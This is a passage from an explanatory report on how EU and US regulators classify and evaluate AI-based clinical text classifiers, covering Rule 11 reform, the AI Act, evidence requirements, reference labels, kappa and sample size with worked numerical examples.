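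A De Novo decision for a class II device also sets terms for competitors. In ContaCT's case, the special controls require the maker of any device of that type to:

- describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations;
- specify the test protocol in advance and show that the device provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a specialist looks at the images;
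- test enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each group;
- state in the labelling when the device may fail, and summarise the test results.

A later maker that uses the 510(k) route must satisfy all of these controls and show equivalence. It must still produce the evidence, but it may have an easier time than Viz.AI because it knows in advance what the FDA wants. Similarly, the first maker to obtain a De Novo decision for software that reads radiology reports would help settle what later makers must prove. The controls might require tests on reports from several hospitals, since radiologists differ so much in how they write.

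The FDA continues to add device types in this way. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two final orders that put analysis software in class II with special controls. One type predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue in place. The other analyses pictures from a swallowed capsule camera, and its controls address risks including false positives and algorithm failure. The FDA made both classifications in December 2023 but took almost three years to write them into the federal code. Competitors did not have to wait, because a device can serve as a predicate as soon as the FDA grants its De Novo request.

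### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace Rule 11, as part of a wider reform that also changes how the EU's AI Act applies to devices. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission argues that several MDR requirements are disproportionate to the risks, and that the cost may lead small companies to withdraw or delay products. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said at a conference that the new rule is meant to match class to clinical risk and keep software with little effect on patients out of a high class, as reported by Al-Faruque (2026) in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*.

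Under the proposed text, software with a medical use is "classified as class I, unless" its output is intended for a disease or condition in one of these situations:

| Class | Operative words |
|---|---|
| III | "in a critical situation with a risk of causing death" or irreversible deterioration |
| IIb | "in a serious situation" with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery; or "to drive clinical management in a critical situation" |
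| IIa | "in a non-serious situation"; or driving management when the situation is serious; or "to inform clinical management" when it is critical or serious |

The separate clause on monitoring disappears, and so does the one that puts all other software in class I.

### Class I or class IIa?

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this text. deGRANDSON, a training company, wrote that the vast majority of medical software would move to class I, where makers need no notified body. COCIR concluded that class I "appears not possible" under the proposed rule. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, likewise says in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) that the exceptions leave class I with no practical relevance.

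COCIR and Bitkom are right on a literal reading. A situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the rule assigns a class above I to all three. It adds no further condition to the words "in a non-serious situation", so the phrase covers every mild case that might otherwise have stayed in class I. Some software now in class I could also move up. The app that turns symbols into speech is one example, because it compensates for a condition and would need at least class IIa under the new wording.

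However, the literal reading would put too much software in class III. Lung cancer is a critical condition that can cause death, so software that only informs its treatment would meet the description of class III, and the strictest class that fits prevails. The clauses that put software for critical situations in classes IIa and IIb would then hardly ever apply, and lawyers are generally reluctant to read a rule in a way that makes half of it redundant.

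The text makes more sense if read as the risk table turned into sentences. The first item for each class corresponds to the "treats or diagnoses" column, even though those words are missing, and the remaining items cover driving and informing. On that reading, seven of the nine cells keep their current class. The other two, driving and informing in a non-serious situation, are not among the exceptions, so they fall to class I. Alkhayat's account supports this reading, since the Commission was trying to follow the IMDRF's matrix and Alkhayat said it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

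| Software | Current table | Proposal, read literally | Proposal, read as a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks referrals for minor sports injuries | IIa | IIa | I |
| Lists follow-up options for a lung nodule | IIa | Up to III | IIa |
| Flags reports of nodules needing follow-up | IIb | Up to III | IIb |
| Scores depression from entered symptoms | IIb | IIb | IIb |

deGRANDSON's prediction fails on both readings for the kind of software that hospitals use on serious illness. It might come closer for consumer apps aimed at minor complaints, if the matrix reading prevails. Most text classifiers that inform care for cancer, stroke or depression would still need a notified body.

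### What industry wants instead

Both associations want more software in class I, so they object to the drafting rather than the aim. COCIR particularly objects to letting the distinction between driving and informing decide whether a notified body is involved. A dispute over those words now usually moves a product between classes that all require a notified body, but under the new rule it could remove the product from review altogether, and makers write their own intended purpose. On the matrix reading, this danger is smaller than COCIR suggests, because driving and informing lead to the same class in a non-serious situation. It is also unclear whether the "risk of causing" death applies to the software's output, the disease or the whole clinical situation.

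COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of whether a health professional meaningfully oversees the software. With such oversight, software for critical and serious situations would be in class IIa. Without it, software for critical situations would be in class III and software for serious situations in class IIb. Software for non-serious situations would always be in class I. Bitkom would prefer to define software as merely informing a decision if it supports a professional's decision, does not itself choose or change a treatment, and is not meant to be followed without clinical judgement.

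Either change would probably bring both the nodule flag and the brain-bleed alert down from class IIb to IIa. The weakness is that clinicians in the invented hospital group review only the reports that the classifier flags, so nobody in the programme sees the ones it misses. Oversight catches false alarms much better than misses, and misses are the greater danger for this product.

The wider device industry is more content with the reform. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) strongly supports its main direction and argues that the reform removes duplicate procedures while leaving the safety and performance requirements unchanged. CPME, which represents national medical associations across Europe, has also sought changes. Its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) begins with the passage on artificial intelligence in medical devices.

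Under the European Commission's proposal, even software that stays in class IIa would face a lighter review. Notified bodies would examine the file of one representative device for both class IIa and class IIb, and for class IIa they would skip the part that explains the design stages. Makers with a clean record could have surveillance audits every 24 months instead of every 12. Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed five years, and periodic reviews would replace recertification. For a company with one text classifier, these changes may save more money than the new Rule 11.

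None of this is law yet. The full Parliament is due to vote in December on its health committee's version, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must then adopt the same text. Until that text applies, the current Rule 11 remains in force, and the maker of a clinical text classifier should plan for class IIa or higher.

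## What the evidence file must prove

Under Article 61 of the MDR, the manufacturer decides how much clinical evidence a medical device needs, based on its characteristics and intended purpose, and has to justify that decision. For software, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (MDCG 2020-1, 2020) sets out three claims the evidence has to support: the output is validly associated with a clinical condition, the software processes its input correctly, and the output is clinically useful in the intended setting. A manufacturer can work on all three at once, but the file has to cover each.

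### The link between label and disease

Valid clinical association is a claim about medicine more than software. For the hypothetical nodule classifier, it means that patients whose reports are labelled "needs follow-up" have a higher risk of lung cancer. The link must be generally accepted by doctors or described in peer-reviewed literature. The manufacturer can usually rely on existing sources, such as professional guidelines and systematic reviews, and the Fleischner Society's criteria are an obvious place to start.

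The society's criteria do not cover patients under 35, patients with weakened immune systems or patients who already have cancer. If the software's intended purpose is to flag nodules in all adults, the manufacturer must either find other evidence for these groups or exclude them.

The group illustrates such a gap with a sleep app whose maker claims that it measures sleep quality and predicts whether patients with sleep apnoea will benefit from a breathing machine. The literature links sleep quality to general health but does not establish that it predicts whether treatment will succeed, so the maker must produce new data for the second claim. The nodule classifier would have the same problem if its maker claimed in a brochure that it could tell malignant nodules from benign ones by the radiologist's wording.

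### From report to label

Technical performance is the software's ability to produce the intended output from its input accurately and reliably. The manufacturer can show this with ordinary software tests and with stored patient data, in this case expert-labelled radiology reports. The group also lists availability, confidentiality and generalisability (performance on the test data carries over to the wider patient population) as relevant properties.

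If a text classifier runs on a vendor's server, an outage could leave a day's reports unprocessed, and the hospital might take the absence of flags to mean that nothing was wrong. The hospital also has to send patient text to that server safely. A model that works on one hospital's reports may do much worse on another's, as happened with the fine-tuned model for PET-CT reports.

### Usefulness in the clinic

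The manufacturer demonstrates clinical performance by testing the software for its intended use, in the intended patients and setting, with every group of intended users. Suggested measures include sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and the number of patients who must be diagnosed or treated for one to benefit.

A manufacturer can show clinical benefit without proving that patients live longer. The MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes a positive effect on how doctors manage a patient, and the group accepts that software may help simply by providing accurate information, since the final outcome depends on later tests and treatment. A manufacturer that claims no measurable outcome for patients can show that users reliably obtain clinically relevant results. But if it advertises earlier cancer diagnosis, it needs evidence that the software achieves this.

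High sensitivity does not guarantee much benefit. Suppose that before the hospital group bought the classifier, its doctors already followed up 150 of the 200 true cases each month and lost track of 50. The classifier flags 184 of the 200. Up to 150 of those would have been followed up anyway, so it catches between 34 and 50 of the patients who would have been lost. Clinicians review 478 flagged reports a month, which is about 10 to 14 reports for each additional patient followed up. The figure depends on why the hospital lost those patients. If their reports were vaguely worded, the classifier may miss them too.

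### When existing data are enough

Under the MDR, a published study counts as clinical data only if it concerns the device itself or another device that the manufacturer can show to be equivalent. Park and colleagues' published results can help a manufacturer describe the state of the art, but they cannot prove how well its own product finds nodules.

Under the MDR, two devices are equivalent only if their technical, biological and clinical characteristics are so similar that there would be no clinically significant difference in their safety or performance. The biological criteria have little relevance to software that never touches a patient. The technical criteria include similar algorithms and conditions of use, and the clinical criteria include the same medical purpose, similar patients and the same kind of user. The manufacturer also needs enough access to the other device's data to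 justify the comparison, which a competitor has little reason to grant.

Two classifiers built on the same language model may not be equivalent, because the prompt can matter as much as it did at Essen. A manufacturer would have to compare the complete products, including prompts that a competitor probably keeps secret. Most manufacturers will find it easier to test their own classifier than to rely on someone else's results.

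The rules are stricter for class III, where a device needs a clinical investigation unless an exception in Article 61 applies. The main exceptions cover:

- a modified version of the manufacturer's own device, if the notified body agrees that the two are equivalent and the existing clinical evaluation is sufficient;
- a device equivalent to another company's, if a contract gives the manufacturer full and continuing access to that company's technical documentation;
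- some devices already sold under the EU's older device laws, and a list of simple products such as sutures and staples.

A start-up with its first text classifier is unlikely to qualify for any of them.

In the lower classes, the manufacturer may not need a new study, or may be able to run the software on stored records. The group says a prospective study, which follows patients from the start of the test, may be required if the output predicts a patient's future or affects decisions about their care. Most clinical text classifiers do one or the other. Yet the group proposes a retrospective study of existing data for the sleep app, which predicts whether treatment will succeed. The nodule classifier's manufacturer could cite that example, but a notified body could reasonably answer that a flag affects care by changing who gets another scan.

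Another of the group's examples is software that finds organs and abnormalities on CT scans. The group considers usability tests sufficient to show conformity when combined with the evidence on clinical association and technical performance. Article 61(10) similarly lets a manufacturer rely on non-clinical tests if clinical data would not be appropriate. The manufacturer must justify this from its risk analysis and must still write a clinical evaluation. The provision may suit software that only copies a nodule's size from a report into a table better than software that decides whether the nodule needs follow-up.

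### How a notified body reads the file

The group's *Clinical evaluation assessment report template* (2020) sets out what a notified body should record when it reviews this evidence. The body's reviewers check whether data from a device claimed to be equivalent are suitable, and whether specific evidence supports each feature the manufacturer describes as innovative. They also look at the instructions for use, user training and plans for collecting data after release. They read the CVs of the people who wrote the clinical evaluation to confirm that they understand research methods, the technology and the disease.

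The manufacturer's plan must describe the intended benefits, the outcomes used to measure them, and how the manufacturer will judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given current medical practice. A plan that lists the nodule classifier's benefit only as "supports radiology workflow" gives reviewers nothing to test. A better plan would specify how many extra patients should receive timely follow-up and how many false alarms the clinic can handle.

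### Risk, software, usability and security

The clinical evidence is one part of the technical documentation. The rest covers how the product might cause harm and how the manufacturer builds and protects it. Manufacturers usually follow international standards for this work, although the MDR does not require it.

Under ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be, reduces the risks and judges whether those that remain are acceptable. For the nodule classifier, the obvious hazard is a missed report. A less direct hazard is that radiologists may stop phoning colleagues about worrying nodules because they assume the software will catch them. Some patients could then be worse off than before, even if the classifier performed exactly as it did in testing.

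IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, from requirements and design to testing, maintenance and the handling of faults. It has rules for components whose development the manufacturer cannot fully document, which it calls software of unknown provenance. A language model rented from a vendor fits that description. The manufacturer has to specify what it needs from the component, track the version it uses and consider the component's known faults. That is difficult if the vendor changes the model without notice.

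Usability testing, usually done to the IEC 62366-1 standard, examines how people use the product and where they make mistakes. Testers might check whether clinicians understand that an unflagged report is not an all-clear. The cybersecurity file covers threats such as theft of patient text or tampering with the labels. In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that connect to the internet to submit a list of the devices' software components and a plan for handling new vulnerabilities.

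The FDA expects much of the same engineering evidence. Its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends which software documentation to submit, with more detail if a fault could kill or seriously injure someone in the absence of safeguards. The brain-bleed alert would probably need the more detailed documentation.

### What the US routes ask for

In the US, what a maker must prove depends on its route to market, so there is no single counterpart to the EU's clinical evaluation. Tests on stored cases may be enough for a 510(k), whereas premarket approval usually requires clinical trials.

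If a competitor already sold a cleared brain-bleed alert that read radiology reports, the maker of the hypothetical alert could compare the two products' misses, false alarms and speed. If no such product existed, the maker would probably have to submit a De Novo request and explain why the time saved for patients with a bleed justifies interrupting doctors with false alarms.

Equivalence means something different in the US. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) states that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if the usual conditions for a 510(k) are met. The manufacturer of a classifier that uses a language model might therefore cite a classifier that uses keyword rules as the predicate. The EU's requirement for similar algorithms would make that comparison much harder.

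### One guidance withdrawn, another still a draft

Until January 2026, the FDA had guidance similar to the EU's three claims. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2017), it adopted a text from the IMDRF, the international regulators' forum, that the Medical Device Coordination Group later drew on too. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its version on 7 January 2026, the day after it published new guidance on clinical decision support. In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, McCarty (2026) wrote that the withdrawal seemed to fit the agency's recent loosening of digital health rules.

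The practical effect is probably small, because the guidance was not binding and the legal tests for a 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval remain the same. But makers have lost a common outline for a file that they could use in both markets. They can still organise their evidence around the three claims, but they can no longer cite a current FDA document that recommends doing so.

The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is now the closest thing to a general FDA checklist for a text classifier. The agency issued it on 7 January 2025. It applies to all the main routes and recommends that a submission include:

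- a description of the device, its user interface and its labelling;
- a risk assessment;
- an account of how the maker collected and managed its data, and how it developed the model;
- validation results, including evidence on whether the device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly;
- plans for cybersecurity and, where relevant, for monitoring performance after release;
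- a public summary, for which the draft offers a model card, a short standard description of an AI model, as one format.

The FDA says that the evidence for a particular medical use may go beyond this list. It encourages manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency early, especially if they use new technology or test methods.

As of early December 2026, the draft is not binding, and it would not become binding if finalised. The FDA labels it "Not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the agency's second-priority list. The FDA has since moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI that year.

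The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests assessing such products somewhat as trainee doctors are assessed. The maker would first run the product through standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, then confirm its performance in conditions close to real care. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists possible methods for this second stage, including retrospective tests on real patient data and "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a clinic without affecting care. The FDA does not think every product would need a prospective study, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

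Lenz says these stages are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz considers it harder for a maker to set acceptance criteria for a product whose answers vary, a problem the paper does not address. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. RAPS reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. The FDA says the paper does not set out what evidence the agency expects.

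### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence, adds duties to those in the MDR. The main guide to how the two laws apply together is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if a notified body must assess it. This covers AI text classifiers in class IIa or above but not those in class I. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that high-risk status does not change the product's class under the MDR.

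The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not cover the keyword classifier at Assuta, even if the MDR treated that classifier as a medical device. It would cover a version based on a language model.

| Duty | What the Act requires | For the nodule classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible, and checks for bias | Reports from hospitals and patients like those the product will serve |
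| Logging | Automatic records of events while the system is in use | The report, label, time and model version |
| Human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance and override it | A way to reject a flag or switch off the classifier |
| Accuracy and robustness | An appropriate level throughout the system's life, with accuracy figures in the instructions | Published rates of missed nodules and false alarms |

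Some of this repeats the MDR. A manufacturer can combine the evidence for both laws in one technical file and one quality management system, and the notified body can assess them together. The logging requirement and the duty to examine the data for bias are more specific than anything in the MDR.

Data governance is awkward for a product built on someone else's language model. The manufacturer can document the reports it used for fine-tuning and testing, but it did not choose the text on which the vendor trained the model, and may know little about it. The Act generally requires vendors of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them some information about their training data. That may not be enough to show whether the data represented the patients whose reports the classifier will read. (The FDA's discussion paper floats a voluntary scheme in which vendors would file such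 information confidentially with the agency.)

Human oversight is difficult too, because clinicians review only flagged reports. They could recheck a random sample of the others, but misses are so rare that, in the invented example, a monthly sample of 500 would contain fewer than one missed nodule on average.

### The 2026 amendments

The AI Act's duties for medical devices do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a comparison by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. The law firm CMS attributes the changes to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting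 up national authorities.

High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027. The list also includes emergency patient triage, so a manufacturer whose classifier ranks patients in an emergency department should check which date applies before relying on the later one.

The amendments delayed the duties, but AI devices that need a notified body remain high-risk and within the Act's full scope. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expected the overlap between the two laws to be settled mainly through the reform of the MDR. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework. If Parliament and the Council adopt that part before August 2028, the duties in the table may never apply to medical devices in their present form. A manufacturer planning a product now still has good reason to keep logs and document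 its data, since these records are easy to make during development and hard to reconstruct later.

### No general minimum accuracy

Neither the EU nor the US sets a general minimum accuracy for clinical text classifiers, such as finding 90% of cases. The MDR requires a diagnostic device to be sufficiently accurate for its intended purpose, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The FDA compares the product with a predicate device or weighs its benefits against its risks.

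A single threshold would be too strict for one use or too lenient for another. The invented classifier's sensitivity of 92% would be a clear improvement in a hospital where nobody checks for forgotten nodules, but it would make care worse in one where the software replaced a nurse who read every report and caught 97%.

Because the manufacturer proposes the standard for judging its own product, it can choose a weak comparison, such as a hospital with no follow-up system. Two notified bodies may disagree about whether that comparison is fair. The group requires manufacturers to weigh benefits and risks against the state of the art, but it defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced technology. A classifier can therefore satisfy the MDR while performing well below the best language models.

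In the US, individual FDA decisions can create a minimum standard for accuracy. Once the FDA has authorised one text classifier, its accuracy becomes a practical benchmark for competitors that name it as a predicate, whether or not that benchmark is demanding.

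## Test data, reference labels and sample size

In an accuracy study, the maker runs the finished classifier on reports the classifier has never processed and compares its labels with a reference standard. Before the test, the maker defines the label, collects reports from hospitals that were not involved in development, and has experts label them without seeing the classifier's labels. The maker then settles the experts' disagreements, locks the classifier's settings and runs the test once. Doing these steps out of order, or repeating the test until the classifier passes, can make a mediocre product look better than it is.

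### The IMDRF principles and the FDA's draft

The IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles for devices that use AI:

1. Understand the intended use, and involve experts from several fields throughout.
2. Follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security.
3. Evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients.
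4. Keep training data and test data independent.
5. Choose reference standards that fit the purpose.
6. Suit the model to the available data and the intended use.
7. Assess how people perform with the device, as well as the device alone.
8. Test under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear, essential information.
10. Monitor models in use, and manage the risks of retraining them.

The IMDRF's list of good machine learning practice principles is practically identical to one that US, UK and Canadian regulators presented in 2021, according to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025). Each principle is a paragraph long, and none sets a numerical requirement. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is much more specific about test data, readers and statistics.

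AI developers often use "validation" to refer to the data on which they tune a model, whereas regulators use it to mean evidence that the finished device works as intended. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) warns about confusing the two meanings. If a start-up submits results from its "validation set", they may come from data it used to build the product.

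A conventional accuracy study still works for a text classifier built on a generative model, because the set of labels is fixed. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as DHInsights quotes it, does say that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. The classifier's inputs vary as much as radiologists' prose does, which is a good reason to test many of them.

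### Defining the label and collecting the reports

Two people can interpret "needs follow-up" differently. They may disagree about a nodule that the report says has been stable for three years, one whose next scan is already booked, or one that the radiologist describes without recommending anything. The maker should settle such cases in a written guide before anyone labels a test report. The guide also has to match the intended purpose. If it excludes vaguely worded reports, the test will be easier than the work the product does in a hospital.

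The FDA says test data should generally come from sites that the developers did not use. It suggests that at least three US sites or health systems in different regions may be appropriate and considers a single site generally inadequate. Performance can drop on outside data, as the PET-CT model's score did.

The IMDRF asks makers to consider every way in which training and test data might be related, including through shared patients and sites. With text, the link can be hard to spot. Two hospitals may use the same report template or send their night scans to the same reporting company. A follow-up report may repeat whole sentences from an earlier one in the training set. (A general-purpose model may also have seen the test text during pretraining.)

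Language also limits the choice of sites. Sakai and Lam found that more than 80% of the studies they reviewed used English-language data. A maker that plans to sell its classifier in Germany and Poland needs to test it on reports in German and Polish. For a US submission, the FDA wants the maker to explain how any foreign data compare with US patients and medical practice.

The simplest sample is a consecutive one, which includes every chest CT report from the chosen hospitals starting on a fixed date. The maker should leave typing errors in the reports, because the FDA says makers should process test data only as the product would in real use.

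### Blind reading and Cohen's kappa

At least two radiologists should label each report. The FDA recommends that they work without knowing each other's decisions, and asks manufacturers to report how many readers took part, their qualifications, what information they had and how much their labels varied. The readers must not see the classifier's output, because seeing a flag may incline them to agree with it.

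Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of reports to which both readers gave the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose radiologists A and B label 1,000 consecutive reports:

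| | B: needs follow-up | B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs follow-up | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: does not | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The two radiologists agreed on 985 of the 1,000 reports, so *p*ₒ is 0.985. By chance, both would say "needs follow-up" for 0.020 × 0.025 = 0.0005 of reports and "does not" for 0.980 × 0.975 = 0.9555, so *p*ₑ is 0.956. Kappa is therefore 0.029 / 0.044, or about 0.66. Raw agreement is as high as 98.5% only because nearly all the reports are easy negatives. The radiologists agreed on half of the 30 reports that at least one of them flagged.

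Kappa depends on how common the label is. Kappa would be 0.97 with the same 15 disagreements in a sample where about half the reports were cases. A manufacturer that adds extra cases to its sample will therefore tend to report a higher kappa than the same readers would reach on routine reports.

A third radiologist can label the 15 disputed reports, preferably without knowing who gave which label. The two readers could instead discuss them, though the more senior one may prevail. Some reports will remain unclear, and the FDA asks makers to plan for those. Dropping them removes the hardest cases and improves every score, so a careful maker would also show results that include them.

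### GPT-4 against two clinicians

Cardamone and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between GPT-4 and two clinicians, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, in classifying 4,553 terms. The terms came from the records of people who had attended US emergency departments for mental health problems, and each appeared in at least 1,000 visits. The model received the list of categories but no worked examples.

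| Task | Terms | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental or physical health | 4,553 | 0.77 (0.75–0.80) |
| 42 mental health categories | 846 | 0.62 (0.59–0.66) |
| 19 physical health categories | 3,707 | 0.69 (0.67–0.70) |

On the first task, GPT-4 matched the clinicians on about 93% of terms. Both put more than 80% of the terms under physical health, so they would have agreed on about 70% by chance.

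A regulator would probably question two weaknesses in the reference labels. First, one clinician labelled the terms and the other reviewed those labels, and they then agreed on a consensus. A reviewer may be inclined to accept a colleague's label, so this design does not measure how often the two would have differed if they had worked alone. Second, a language model suggested the labels for the physical health terms, and the clinicians then corrected them. GPT-4's agreement with those labels may partly be agreement with another language model.

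The study was meant to help build prediction models for research, and its method was reasonable for that. It tested GPT-4 on short terms, such as "depressive symptoms", that other software had already extracted from the records, so its results are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would classify a whole clinical note.

### How reader disagreement limits measured accuracy

If radiologist A's labels were the reference standard, radiologist B's sensitivity would be 75%, because B flagged 15 of the 20 cases that A flagged. If B's labels were the reference standard, A's sensitivity would be 60% (15 of 25). A classifier with 95% sensitivity against A's labels alone would match them more closely than a qualified colleague does, and might be reproducing A's mistakes. This is more likely if A also labelled the training data.

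Errors in the reference standard can also make a good classifier look bad. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports are true cases, and the expert panel misses 10 of them and wrongly labels 49 of the other 9,800 reports (0.5%) as cases. The reference standard then contains 239 cases, of which 190 are real. A perfect classifier would flag only 190 of those 239, so its measured sensitivity would be about 79% and it would fail a test that required 90%.

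The maker can reduce errors in the reference labels by using more readers or by having them reread difficult reports. It should not recheck only the reports on which the classifier and the panel disagree. Correcting those labels can only raise the classifier's measured accuracy, while errors that the classifier and the panel share go unnoticed.

### What the report says and what is true of the patient

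The FDA says the reference standard should reflect the clinical task. For the nodule classifier, there are at least three candidates:

| Reference standard | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the report | What the radiologist wrote | Nodules that the radiologist overlooked never count as misses |
| Experts reread the scan | What is visible in the images | It takes far longer, and experts disagree about scans too |
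| Later diagnosis | Whether the patient had cancer | A harmless nodule may still have needed follow-up, and some patients never return |

If radiologists leave 10% of the nodules that need follow-up out of their reports, a classifier that finds 95% of the reported nodules finds only 85.5% of all nodules that need follow-up. A hospital that reads "95% sensitivity" may assume that the product misses one patient in 20 when it misses about one in seven.

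The software's intended purpose should determine the choice of reference labels. Labels based on the report text are suitable for software that flags reports describing a nodule. If the maker claims that the software finds patients with neglected nodules, it also needs evidence from scans or outcomes. The IMDRF asks makers to record why they chose a reference standard and to understand its limitations.

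### How many true cases the study needs

Park and colleagues' best single model missed 5 of 29 lung findings that needed follow-up, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 65% to 92%. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The FDA does not generally accept a main analysis that ignores this uncertainty. A maker can instead show that the lower end of the interval is above a performance goal set in advance.

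If the maker of the nodule classifier wants to show that its sensitivity is above 90%, the FDA expects a clinical justification for that goal, for example from the literature. According to the IMDRF draft, whether performance is adequate depends on how serious the condition is, whether another check would catch errors, and whether the output leads directly to action.

The maker has improved the classifier since the earlier examples and believes its true sensitivity is now 95%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if that belief is right, and a two-sided 5% test. The normal approximation gives the number of true cases:

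*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the goal (0.90) and *p*₁ is the expected sensitivity (0.95). The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. The two square roots are 0.300 and 0.218, so:

*n* = (0.588 + 0.183)² / 0.05² ≈ 238

The maker rounds this up to 240 cases. At a prevalence of 2%, finding that many would take about 12,000 consecutive reports, or roughly five weeks of the hospital group's output. If two radiologists each read every report at one minute per reading, they would need 400 hours in total, plus time to resolve disagreements.

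To pass, the classifier must flag at least 226 of the 240 cases (94.2%), which gives a confidence interval of 90.4% to 96.5%. If it flags only 225, the lower end falls just below the required 90%. Even a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% will fail about one time in five.

The required number of true cases rises steeply as the expected sensitivity approaches the goal. The original classifier, with an expected sensitivity of 92%, would need about 1,670 true cases among more than 83,000 reports to show that it exceeds 90%. If its maker lowered the goal to 85%, about 176 true cases would be enough. The maker therefore has an incentive to choose a modest goal, which gives reviewers a reason to examine its justification.

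The sample size calculation assumes that the reports are independent. Two reports on the same patient often describe the same nodule in similar words, so the second adds less information. The FDA says the analysis should account for this correlation, because otherwise the confidence intervals will be too narrow. If every patient contributed two reports and the correlation between results for the same patient were 0.5, the maker would need 1.5 times as many cases, or 360. Using one report per patient avoids the problem.

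### Fixing the threshold and testing once

Many classifiers give each report a score between 0 and 1 and flag reports that score above a threshold. A prompted model may output only yes or no, so the relevant settings are the prompt, the model version and any controls on randomness. The maker chooses the threshold or these other settings using development data and then freezes them.

The FDA asks how the maker chose any threshold and whether the version it tested differs from the one it will sell. It also wants the study protocol and statistical plan finished before the study begins, even if the study uses reports archived years earlier.

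Suppose a maker tries ten prompts on the test reports and submits the best result. If each prompt had a true sensitivity of exactly 90%, each would have about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

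If the software fails a test and the developers read the reports it missed and edit the prompt to catch them, those reports become development data. The manufacturer then needs new reports for another test, and the FDA expects the manufacturer to justify any repeat test.

The study also needs a rule, set in advance, for how to count reports that the classifier cannot process. The FDA gives the example of two apps that use the same model to detect skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app appears more accurate, perhaps only because it excludes the difficult cases. A text classifier could do the same by returning an error for long or badly formatted reports. If it failed to process 10 of the 240 cases and flagged 219 of the other 230, the maker could advertise a sensitivity of 95%. Counting the errors as misses, as the FDA suggests for a worst-case analysis,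 gives 91%, which is too low for the product to pass.

### Saving work with an enriched sample

The radiologists would spend most of the 400 hours labelling reports that have nothing to do with nodules. The maker can save time by enriching the sample, which means deliberately including a higher proportion of cases than occurs naturally. With 240 cases and 960 non-cases, the radiologists would label 1,200 reports instead of 12,000.

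Enriching the test sample with cases inflates the positive predictive value, although it does not in itself change sensitivity or specificity. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, the classifier would flag 228 cases and about 29 non-cases in this sample, for a positive predictive value of 89%. At the hospital's prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value would be 39%.

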